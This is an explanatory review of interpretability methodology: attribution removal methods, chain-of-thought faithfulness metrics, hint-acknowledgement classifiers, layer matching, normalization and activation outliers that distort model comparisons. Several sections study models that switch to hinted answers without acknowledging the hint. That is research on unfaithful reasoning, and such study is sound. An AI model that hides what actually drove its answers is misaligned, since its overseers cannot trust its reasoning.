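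Basu and Chakraborty found that replacing tokens instead of deleting them reversed the order of two models on a sentence-inference task. With attention weights as the attribution, Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and Qwen 2.5 had 77.3%. Under replacement, Llama fell to 42.6%, worse than chance, while Qwen barely changed, at 77.5%. With gradients as the attribution, Llama's win rate was about 83% under both methods, so the drop came from the combination of model, attribution and removal method.

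Most of the differences were much smaller. The median gap between the two removal methods was 1.7 percentage points on short texts, and only 5 of 28 comparisons crossed the 55% line that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rates, possibly because deleting 80% of a review leaves little readable text. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two removal methods and trusting a result more when the methods agree, as they do for Qwen. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because replacing words with tokens from unrelated examples also produces text that nobody would write.

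## Can chain-of-thought faithfulness rates be compared across models and studies?

Chain-of-thought faithfulness rates from different studies are rarely comparable, because the studies use different tests, prompts and definitions of a faithful answer. Rates for several models within one study are easier to compare, but they still depend on how accurate each model is and which hints influence it.

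A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. It is faithful if it reflects the process that determined the answer. Researchers can measure the full model's output, which is the target for circuit faithfulness, and the effect of removing tokens, which is the target for attribution faithfulness. But they have no independent record of the process that led to an answer, so each test of chain-of-thought faithfulness measures a stand-in for it.

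The scores are also in different units, and no formula converts one into another. Circuit scores are usually fractions of a logit difference, and attribution scores are average drops in the model's output. A chain-of-thought rate of 75% may mean that a model mentioned a hint in three quarters of the cases where the hint changed its answer.

### Answers with and without reasoning

The best-known comparison across model sizes comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested Anthropic models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. To compare models of different sizes, they used a cheaper measure:

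unfaithfulness = share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning

If a model gives the same answer with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, its answer may have been fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Lanham and colleagues measured how often answers changed in models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. The 13-billion-parameter model's answers changed most often on six of the tasks, so it counted as the most faithful on those six. On addition problems, answers stayed the same more often in larger models and on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

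However, accuracy limits how often answers can change. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, the largest model scored 96% both with and without reasoning. It was wrong on about 4% of the questions each time, so its answers could differ on at most 8% of them, whatever role the reasoning played. On algebra problems, it scored 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, so every answer could have changed. The attainable range differs between models and tasks, as it does for input attributions.

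Lanham and colleagues also point out that a model can write a faithful account of its reasoning after reaching a conclusion. A student who solves 7 × 8 from memory and then writes out the steps may or may not be describing how they got the answer, and the unchanged answer doesn't show whether they are.

### A correction for favorite letters

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three open model families: Llama 2, FLAN-T5 (with the related FLAN-UL2) and a version of Pythia trained on human preferences. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 99.6% of the algebra questions. It almost always picked the same letter, and its accuracy was hardly better than chance.

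Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the options and asking again without reasoning:

letter repetition = share of questions with the same letter before and after shuffling

normalized unfaithfulness = unfaithfulness / letter repetition

The correction removed most of the small models' apparent unfaithfulness. The Pythia models' uncorrected scores formed a V-shaped curve like the one for Anthropic's models, although the most faithful size was 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. The correction made the V much shallower. Llama 2 models became less faithful as they got larger, with or without the correction.

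But across models and tasks, accuracy explained 74% of the variance in the normalized score, compared with 2.5% in the original score. Four hypothetical models show how this can happen. Each answers questions with four options, and its reasoning has no effect on its answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalized unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
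| Always picks A | 25% | 100% | 100% | **1.0** |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | **1.0** |
| Knows half the answers and guesses the rest | 62.5% | 62.5% | 25% | **2.5** |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 100% | 25% | **4.0** |

The correction works as intended in the first two rows, where it gives the same score to two models that can only guess. But in the last three rows, the normalized score is exactly four times the accuracy. A model that can answer correctly will give that answer both times, and will choose its new letter after the options are shuffled. Higher accuracy therefore raises the numerator, and it lowers the denominator compared with a model that tends to pick the same letter.

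Some of the real results look very similar. On the easier science questions, the three Llama 2 models had accuracies of 73%, 83% and 92% with reasoning, and repeated their answers 76%, 83% and 92% of the time. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may also have absorbed the content of the reasoning steps into their weights, so they can reach the answer without writing the steps. They advise against using the rate of changed answers to assess faithfulness.

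They also tried a more direct correction, ordering the answer options differently with and without reasoning. The smallest Pythia model then gave the same answer both times on only 24% of the algebra questions. But accuracy explained even more of the variance in this score (86%), because the small models' preference for certain letters no longer hid its effect.

Testing each model only on questions it gets wrong without reasoning would reduce the effect of accuracy, but the questions would then differ between models. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) still lists the original measure among the standard probes. It describes larger models as generally more faithful in the 2023 study, but Lanham and colleagues reported the opposite there for most tasks.

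### Hints that change the answer

Most recent rates come from a different test. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favors option D, and select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases where the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

A model can do well on Lanham and colleagues' test, which measures how often answers change, and still do badly on this one. It might depend on every step it writes but never mention the hint that led it to take those steps.

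Published faithfulness rates for a single model, DeepSeek-R1, vary widely. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 39% in 2025, while *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports 59%. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, obtained 74.8%, 91.6% and 94.8% by classifying the same responses in three ways. Young's figures differ only because of the classification method, but the three studies also differ in other ways, so the gap between 39% and 94.8% has no single explanation.

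### Three classifiers, one set of responses

Young used 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models had switched to a hinted wrong answer. Each classifier labelled every case.

- **Keyword detector (74.4% faithful):** 38 text patterns look for explicit references to the hint, such as "the professor suggested". A match counts as faithful.
- **Pipeline (82.6%):** the same patterns run first, and three language models vote on the cases without a match. This can only add to the keyword detector's total.
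- **Claude Sonnet 4 (69.7%):** a single language model judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. A passing mention isn't enough.

Suppose a model writes that a professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and concludes that the answer is also B. The keyword detector classifies this response as faithful because it mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classifies it as unfaithful because it presents the chemistry as the reason. A mention of the hint is enough for someone screening responses for outside influence, while someone who wants to know why the model chose B needs the text to explain how the hint affected the choice.

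The choice of standard matters most for sycophancy hints, in which a person suggests an answer. The pipeline rated 97.3% of those cases faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated 53.9% faithful. They disagreed on 885 cases, and only the pipeline rated 883 of those faithful. For hints that point to an answer in the question's metadata, Claude Sonnet 4 rated more cases faithful than the pipeline did, because it accepted vague references that matched no keyword.

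Classifiers can also produce similar overall rates while disagreeing on many individual cases. For hints that exploit the grading system, the two classifiers gave opposite labels to 19% of cases, but their overall rates were close (80.6% and 77.7%) because most of the disagreements cancelled out.

The classifiers also rank the models differently.

| Model | Keyword detector | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 | Rank, pipeline → Claude Sonnet 4 |
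|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% | **1 → 7** |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% | 2 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% | 4 → 5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% | **9 → 3** |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% | 12 → 12 |

The 95% confidence interval around the pipeline's overall rate (81.9% to 83.3%) covers only sampling error, so it doesn't reflect the choice of classifier, which moves the rate by 12.9 points.

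Measured faithfulness also depends on which part of the response researchers examine. In *Lie to Me*, a companion study of the same models, Young (2026) found by keyword search that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are often short summaries that leave out much of the reasoning anyway. In either case, a study that examines only final answers would report far lower faithfulness.

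In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava question whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful. They argue that any short text must omit much of what a network computed, so a missing hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it false. They found that, in some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other metrics. They also found that models mention hints much more often when they have a larger budget for generating reasoning. For example, if a model mentions a hint in 40% of its responses, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five independent responses will mention it.

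### Metrics that fail on wrong answers

Human labels are an imperfect check on these metrics. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) collected people's judgments of chains of thought from four models and measured how well standard metrics agreed with them, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On logic questions, the test that inserts mistakes into the reasoning had a kappa of 0.30 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 0.06 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test that cuts the reasoning short agreed with people more on Gemini (0.13) than on GPT-4o-mini (0.02). A difference between two models' scores on one of these tests may therefore reflect how well the test works on each model.

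Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, 2026) divided the benchmark's chains by whether the final answer was right. They scored each metric by the probability that it rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
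| Effect of removing a step | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Language model as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The first metric averages how much the probability of the final answer changes when a researcher deletes one step of the reasoning. A larger change is supposed to indicate more faithful reasoning, but when the answers were right, the metric scored faithful reasoning lower than unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work around a missing step, while a justification written for a predetermined answer fails without it. The same objection applies to Lanham and colleagues' measure, which also treats dependence on the written text as a sign of faithfulness.

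On wrong answers, none of the metrics did detectably better than chance, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. The language-model judge still worked, but less well. This gap is serious because 69% of the chains people labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers.

Accuracy therefore affects human-labelled rates as well, but it makes a model look more faithful, not less faithful as in Bentham and colleagues' normalized score. People judged that 14% of the chains with right answers were unfaithful, compared with 45% of those with wrong answers. If two models both had these rates, one with 90% accuracy would have 17% of its chains labelled unfaithful, and one with 50% accuracy would have 29%.

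Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators could probably see whether each answer was right, which may have influenced their labels. But the step-removal metric also gave results in the wrong direction in a separate experiment with hints, which needed no annotators.

### Attempts at a common standard

There is no accepted standard for measuring chain-of-thought faithfulness. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes all current metrics as proxies and recommends using several. It tests whether improving a model on one metric also improves it on the others.

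The proxies agree only weakly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares a new metric with existing ones on one model and one set of logic questions. The new metric's rank correlations were about 0.10 with metrics that edit the text, 0.25 with one that makes the model unlearn knowledge, and 0.30 with one based on the model's internal circuits. The paper treats this as expected because the metrics test different properties. If so, averaging them into one faithfulness score would make little sense.

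Different ways of scoring one intervention agree much better than different interventions do. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) studies reasoning in many languages and scores each intervention in three ways. Two of these scores, the change in the answer's probability and the change in its log-probability, ranked individual responses almost identically, with correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. The choice of intervention therefore seems to matter far more than the choice of scale.

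Faithfulness still differed between models when everything else was the same. *The Reliance Hypothesis* also tests whether the languages and tasks with high faithfulness in one model have high faithfulness in another. The correlation was 0.52 between Qwen and Llama but only 0.10 between Qwen and Aya. A finding that reasoning is more faithful in one language than in another may therefore hold for only one model.

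*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes metrics that don't require hints and tries to validate them by checking whether they rank two models in the same order as a hint test does. This is a weak check, since a metric with no information would match that order half the time.

*SIFT* (2026) sets a more demanding test for the classifiers. A good classifier should keep its label after a harmless edit to the reasoning and change it after an edit that alters whether the reasoning is faithful. The score combines the two requirements with a harmonic mean, so a classifier that labels everything faithful gets zero. The test could expose unreliable classifiers, but it wouldn't make the rates from different classifiers interchangeable. If the edits removed every trace of the hint, a classifier that detects any mention of the hint and one that checks whether the hint is given as a reason could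 both pass.

### Comparisons under fixed conditions

Young's study used the same hints, prompts and questions for every model and scored the results with three classifiers. Its 12 models form 66 pairs, and 49 of these (74%) stay in the same order under all three classifiers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, for example, always scores at least 50 percentage points higher on faithfulness than Seed-1.6-Flash. Of the 17 pairs that change order, 11 involve Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B. The order of two models is therefore fairly safe to report when the gap between them is large, but which model ranks as the most faithful depends on the classifier.

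Some comparisons between hints also hold under both the pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4. Models acknowledge unethically obtained information more often than hints from the grading system, and acknowledge those more often than hints based on their own earlier answers. The rank of sycophancy hints is not consistent, because they had the highest rate under the pipeline but the second lowest under Claude Sonnet 4.

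Even under fixed conditions, models are scored on different cases, because a case counts only if the hint changed the model's answer. The number of these cases ranged from 554 for MiniMax-M2.5 to 1,308 for Qwen3.5-27B. Suppose two models both acknowledge 80% of the grader hints and 50% of the sycophancy hints they follow. If the first follows 300 grader hints and 100 sycophancy hints, its overall rate is 72.5%, while a second model with those counts reversed has a rate of 57.5%. Comparing rates within each hint type, or giving each type the same weight in every model, removes this difference.

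The hint may also have had no effect in some of the selected cases. Angdembay and colleagues chose problems that a model got wrong without a hint and right with one. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Coincidental switches should be rarer in Young's study, which used hints to wrong answers and a sampling temperature of zero, whereas Angdembay and colleagues used hints to right answers and sampled with some randomness. Asking each question several times without a hint would show how often a model switches by chance.

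Young recommends applying at least two classifiers to the same responses and reporting the range, along with the full prompt for any language-model judge. Running Claude Sonnet 4 on all 10,276 cases cost only $48.99.

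## How do architecture and choice of layer distort comparisons between models?

Two models can seem to work differently because researchers measured one of them at too late a layer, chose prompts where its output had no room to change, or used a formula that doesn't fit its architecture. These errors are hard to notice because the resulting numbers look ordinary.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six such errors from a research program on how language models decide to refuse harmful requests. The program studied four open models, OLMo-3 7B from the research institute Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The evidence is narrow because it all comes from this one program, the key experiments used between 7 and 42 prompts or pairs of prompts, and Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated each error on only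 one or two models. The list also leaves out any errors that nobody caught.

### An asymmetry that depended on the layer

The experiments in the companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), used pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's funds honestly. Patching activations from the harmful request into a run on the harmless one adds harmful content, and the reverse patch removes it. The outcome is a refusal score, which measures how far the activation just before the answer points along a "refusal direction". This direction is the average activation on requests the model refuses minus the average on requests it accepts.

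An asymmetry score compares the two patches:

A = (|effect of adding| − |effect of removing|) / (|effect of adding| + |effect of removing|)

A is 1 if only adding harmful content has an effect, −1 if only removing it does, and 0 if both effects are equally large.

Reblitz-Richardson first measured A at layer 16 of 32 in both Llama and OLMo. In Llama, adding harmful content raised the refusal score by 0.142 and removing it lowered the score by 0.014, so A was 0.128 / 0.156, or 0.82. Llama's refusals therefore seemed easy to trigger and hard to reverse. In OLMo, A was −0.20.

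| | Llama 3.1 | OLMo-3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at layer 16 | 0.82 | −0.20 | **1.03** (before rounding) |
| A at layer 12 | −0.28 | −0.54 | **0.26** |
| Effect of adding ÷ effect of removing, layer 16 | 10 | 0.67 | |
| Effect of adding ÷ effect of removing, layer 12 | 0.56 | 0.30 | |

Repeating the patch at other layers suggested a different explanation. Removing harmful content lowered Llama's refusal score by 0.12 at layer 8, 0.11 at layer 12 and 0.20 at layer 14, but hardly at all at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusal was already determined by then. OLMo's was not, since the same patch at layer 16 still lowered its score by 0.62. At layer 12, before refusal was determined in either model, the difference in A shrank to 0.26. The remaining gap may be noise, because Llama's 95% interval at that layer runs from −0.47 to 0.03 and there is no interval for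 the difference.

Independent work on Llama fits this account. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, erased the information at individual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, one layer at a time. On arithmetic and two-step reasoning questions, erasing it in the second half of the network, past the midpoint at layer 16, had little effect on the answer.

Early commitment doesn't fully explain the pattern, however, because adding harmful content at layer 16 still clearly raised Llama's refusal score, so the decision was not fixed in both directions. The results at layer 12 show that the latch isn't a general property of Llama's refusals, but they don't show why it appears at layer 16.

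One difference between the models remained. Reblitz-Richardson restricted the patch to a few directions that represent moral content and measured how much of the full effect this preserved. At layer 12 in Llama, the restricted patch kept 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on the model's moral judgments. In OLMo, it kept 43% and 53%. Reblitz-Richardson infers that Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content, while OLMo's depend mostly on a narrower signal of harm.

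The OLMo part of this result also varies with the layer. At layer 16, the shares were 24% and 66%, a gap of 42 percentage points instead of 10. Reblitz-Richardson treats the 10-point gap as real but calls a 12-point gap in Qwen unresolved. The contrast in refusal between Llama (85%) and OLMo (43%) is better evidence of a difference than the gap within OLMo.

### Prompts that leave no room to move

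Using the same prompts for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because one model may already be close to its ceiling. In an earlier experiment, the same kind of patch lowered OLMo's refusal score by an average of 0.083. In Llama, it raised the score for some pairs of requests and lowered it for others, with a median change of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31.

Reblitz-Richardson checked whether the patch worked in Llama by measuring a second outcome it should affect, the model's moral judgment. Moral judgment shifted consistently, so the patch was working. The problem was specific to refusal, probably because refusal was saturated. Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, while OLMo rarely refused requests of this kind.

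Saturation also made a ratio unreliable in Llama. In OLMo, the patch restricted to moral content lowered the refusal score by 0.028, which is 34% of the full patch's effect. For moral judgment, the share was 52%. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to compare these two shares in Llama too, but the full patch had almost no average effect on Llama's refusals. The refusal share therefore had a denominator near zero, and the 95% interval for the comparison ran from −2.3 to 4.9.

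More prompts of the same kind would not have helped, because they would only have given a more precise estimate of a near-zero denominator. The comparison was also inconclusive in OLMo, but the denominator there was usable, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough for a conclusive result.

Saturation probably explains only part of the original result. A ceiling should make individual changes small, but Llama's were large and inconsistent. In a later test with 36 pairs of requests near the boundary, where Llama refused 40% to 70% of the time, removing harmful content at layer 16 still had no consistent effect. Patching at too late a layer may therefore have contributed.

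One way to avoid saturation is to write requests of increasing severity, from planning a household budget to laundering money, and test each model on those it refuses about half the time. The models then start from similar refusal rates, but on different prompts.

Only 5.6% of harmful requests had intermediate refusal rates in GPT-OSS, so Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the model's reasoning instead. Arguments that a request was harmful made GPT-OSS refuse all 7 harmless requests, but arguments that a request was acceptable did not make it comply with any of the 7 harmful ones. A was therefore 1. Its confidence interval had zero width because resampling seven failures always gives seven failures. But a model that complied 35% of the time would also produce seven failures in a row in about 5% of experiments. When Reblitz-Richardson tried progressively stronger arguments, GPT-OSS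 complied with 6 of 10 harmful requests, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat.

Saturation inside the network can distort comparisons too. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients, misses important components when attention is saturated. Suppose a head puts 99.75% of its attention on one token, and a patch would reduce this to 12%. The slope near 100% is so flat that the gradient predicts a fall of only 2 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for later steps. Without the fix, a model with more saturated attention could appear to have fewer important heads.

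### Where the network normalizes

Llama and Qwen normalize the input to each attention or MLP block and add the block's raw output to the residual stream. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 normalize the output before adding it. Attribution methods that add up the heads' raw outputs therefore work in Llama but not in OLMo 2 or OLMo 3.

Reblitz-Richardson found this error by checking a sum. The contributions of all the heads, all the MLP blocks and the starting vector to the refusal direction should add up to the residual stream's value in that direction, so the ratio of the sum to that value should be 1. The ratio was 1.0008 in Llama and 3.05 in OLMo.

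The normalization in OLMo is

norm(x) = γ × x / rms(x), where rms(x) = √(mean of x² + ε)

Here x is the block's raw output at one token, γ is a learned scale for each entry of the vector, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The correction for an attention block has five steps:

1. Add up the raw outputs of all the heads in the block to get x.
2. Calculate rms(x).
3. Divide each entry of γ by rms(x) to get a multiplier for that entry.
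4. Multiply every head's raw output by these multipliers.
5. Project the results onto the direction of interest and add them to the contributions from the other blocks.

All heads in the block must share the same multipliers. Suppose two heads produce (2, 0) and (1, 3), and γ is 1. Their sum is (3, 3), rms(x) is 3, and the block adds (1, 1) to the residual stream. If the first entry is the direction of interest, the heads' raw contributions are 2 and 1, which add up to three times the true total of 1. Dividing both by rms(x) gives 2/3 and 1/3, which have the correct total. Normalizing each head by its own size would give the wrong total.

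The correction brought OLMo's ratio from 3.05 to 0.9999. Dividing every contribution by 3.05 would also have fixed the total, but not the individual contributions, because the multipliers differ between blocks. The correction raised the MLP blocks' share from 23% to 38%. Llama's share was 30%, so without the correction Llama would have wrongly appeared to rely more on its MLP blocks than OLMo.

The program's original check accepted any ratio above 0.90, so a ratio of 3.05 passed. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. Activation patching doesn't have this problem, because it runs the real network, including the normalization.

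Normalization placement may also affect what individual neurons do. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examines Meta's OPT models. The 350-million-parameter version normalizes after each block, and the others normalize before it. That version was the only one without dead neurons (neurons that never activate), and its neurons responded less selectively to particular phrases. A trend across model sizes that included it would mix the effects of size and architecture. But because only one model normalizes this way, the evidence that normalization caused these differences is weak.

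### A few very large activations

Researchers often ask whether two directions in a model are related, for instance whether the refusal direction overlaps with the directions for moral content. To judge whether an overlap is large, Reblitz-Richardson compares it with the overlap of random directions drawn from a distribution with the same variances and correlations as the model's activations.

This comparison becomes unreliable when a few entries of the activation vector are far larger than the rest. Suppose a vector has 1,000 entries, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the others with 1. A typical random vector has about 100 or −100 in the large entry, while all its other entries together have a length of about 32. Two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.91 or −0.91. Without the large entry, the similarity would typically be within about 0.03 of zero.

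In Reblitz-Richardson's measurements, a single entry held 59% of the variance in Qwen and 32% in Llama, but no entry in OLMo held more than 1.4%. In Qwen, 95% of random directions had an overlap with moral content below 0.92, compared with 0.36 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo. An overlap of 0.5 would therefore be unusual for a random direction in Llama or OLMo but not in Qwen.

The main remedy is to divide each entry by its standard deviation before comparing directions. In OLMo, which has no dominant entry, this left the conclusions unchanged, as expected. An alternative is to remove the largest entries. In one test on Qwen, the two remedies gave opposite results. After rescaling, the refusal direction overlapped with moral content more than the control directions did (0.20 compared with 0.10), but after removal it overlapped less (0.21 compared with 0.45 to 0.55). The same conflict appeared in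 Llama. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that neither remedy can fix such a measurement and that researchers should take it at another token position or with another prompt format.

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 20 of 24 recent open models met a standard criterion for very large activations. These activations depend on token position. Llama's dominant entry affected the tokens of the request but not the token just before the answer, where Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal.

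Differences in activation size can also distort comparisons between layers. Reblitz-Richardson reported in an earlier paper that a measure of fragility differed by a factor of 7 to 15 between early and late layers. Adjusting for the typical size of activations in each layer reduced the factor to about 2.

### Matching layers by relative depth

Layer 12 of Llama and layer 12 of OLMo are at the same relative depth because both models have 32 layers. When the number of layers differs, researchers usually match layers by relative depth, so layer 16 of 32 corresponds to layer 14 of 28.

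There is good evidence that matching layers by relative depth works as a rough guide. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations in each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from those in each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared layers across 24 models from five developers. For each of 2,048 web texts, they found the 10 other texts with the most similar activations in a given layer, then counted how many of them were also among the 10 most similar in a layer of another model. In every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths shared more of these texts than other layers did.

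The correspondence is only approximate, though. In one of Wolfram and Schein's examples, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B agreed on 7 of the 10 texts. These layers are 31% of the way through Llama's 32 layers and 48% of the way through Gemma's 42. Matching by relative depth would have paired Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13. The early layers of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80, matched almost one-to-one, but many of Llama's middle layers corresponded to only a few of Mistral's. The pattern also depended on the text. A base model and its instruction-tuned version had similar late layers on web text but not on instructions.

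Wolfram and Schein found that middle layers match their counterparts in other models as closely as early and late layers do. However, *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compares five models at fixed relative depths and reports correlations of only 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle layers, compared with about 0.65 at the final layer. These results could both be right if middle layers have close counterparts at slightly different relative depths, because comparing at fixed depths would then pair mismatched layers.

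A layer may also correspond to several layers in another model. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct one model's activations from another's and to learn how much weight to give each layer. Across 42 pairings of seven models, the network usually drew on a band of neighboring layers. For models of similar size, this method scored 0.83 on one retrieval test, compared with 0.73 for matching layers by relative depth, but on another test the scores were almost equal (0.455 and 0.447).

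Similar activations don't guarantee that a patch will have similar effects. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) studies how models match names written in different scripts. In Qwen, the patching effect was concentrated between 43% and 61% of the way through the network. In Mistral-Small, it peaked 28% of the way through with Marathi prompts and 45% with English prompts. Qwen's layer 16 corresponds to layer 23 in Mistral-Small, where the effect was 0.01 in Marathi and 0.00 in English. A researcher who tested only that layer would wrongly conclude that Mistral-Small lacked the mechanism.

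The best layer can vary between behaviours within one model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests interpretability methods on models trained to have known quirks. In a 16-layer OLMo model, steering best revealed a quirk about Italian food at the middle layer and one about military submarines at later layers.

Testing every layer in both models avoids guessing which layers correspond. But comparing only each model's largest effect would favor the deeper model, because more layers give more chances for a large estimate by luck. If no layer had any effect and the estimates were independent, the largest of 20 estimates would average about 1.9 standard errors above zero, and the largest of 80 about 2.4. Choosing each model's layer on half of the prompts and measuring the effect on the other half removes this bias.

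### Models with different numbers of heads and layers

The size of a component's effect depends on how the model distributes computation across its components. If one head raises the right answer's logit by 4 in one model, and eight heads raise it by 0.5 each in another, the heads' total contribution is the same, but the strongest head's effect is eight times as large in the first model.

Bhardia and colleagues' study of number comparison shows how much the strongest heads can differ between models. All six models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. Each score below is the recovery fraction from patching a single head, measured with the logit of one answer.

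| Model | Number of heads | Strongest head | Second-strongest head | Layer of the strongest head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 448 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 17 of 28 (61%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 576 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,152 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,024 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 672 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 25 of 42 (60%) |

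The number of heads doesn't explain the differences. Qwen3 4B has the most heads and the second-highest score, while Gemma has fewer heads than Llama but scores about a third as high. Multiplying each score by the number of heads therefore wouldn't make the models comparable.

These scores also give limited support to Bhardia and colleagues' conclusion that Llama spreads the task over more heads than the Qwen models do. Llama's strongest head recovered 2.6 times as much as its second-strongest, compared with 1.1 times in Qwen3 1.7B. The better evidence for their conclusion is that Llama's activations distinguished the two answers at layer 13, before its strongest head at layer 15. In the Qwen models, the distinction appeared only after the layer with the strongest heads.

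A cumulative measure depends less on any single head. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the top ten heads accounted for 45% of the heads' specific contribution to the refusal direction, and that reaching 80% took 67 heads. Comparing curves of cumulative share against number of heads shows how concentrated a function is in each model. For patching effects, researchers need to patch the heads together, because self-repair can make the joint effect differ from the sum of the separate effects.

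Kramár and colleagues tested search methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They avoided comparing raw effects by counting how many runs each method needed to find a model's most important components, then dividing by the number needed if the correct order were already known. They reported neurons and parts of attention heads separately because they expected their typical effect sizes to differ.

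Layers raise the same problem as heads. If deeper models spread similar computations over more layers, as Csordás and colleagues' results suggest, ablating one layer removes less of a computation in an 80-layer model than in a 32-layer one. Fixed windows have this problem too, since the five-layer window that Zhang and Nanda used to study factual recall covers 10% of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers but 18% of GPT-J's 28. Patching the whole residual stream at a matched depth is less sensitive to the number of layers because it replaces everything the model has computed up to that point at the patched position.

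## Can random interventions supply a common unit for different models?

Random interventions can supply a common unit if the models that react most to them also react most to meaningful interventions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found this pattern across four models on three of four measures.

The unit comes from research on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way, for example towards taking risks. If the same kind of push has a larger effect in one model than in another, the first model may be more sensitive to risk, or it may react more to any push. To tell these apart, researchers add random directions of equal strength to the same model and measure how much their effects vary:

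effect in control standard deviations = effect of the steering vector / standard deviation of the random directions' effects

The table shows two invented models that choose between a risky and a safe option.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the risky option, steered away from risk and towards it | −0.6 → 0.6 | −0.25 → 0.25 |
| Probability of the risky option | 35% → 65% | 44% → 56% |
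| **Effect in log-odds** | **1.2** | **0.5** |
| Standard deviation of random directions' effects | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| **Effect in control standard deviations** | **4** | **10** |

Steering changes behaviour more in A, so the log-odds or the probabilities are the right numbers for predicting how often each model will gamble. The vector stands out more from random directions in B, which helps in judging whether it captures something specific but doesn't make B easier to steer.

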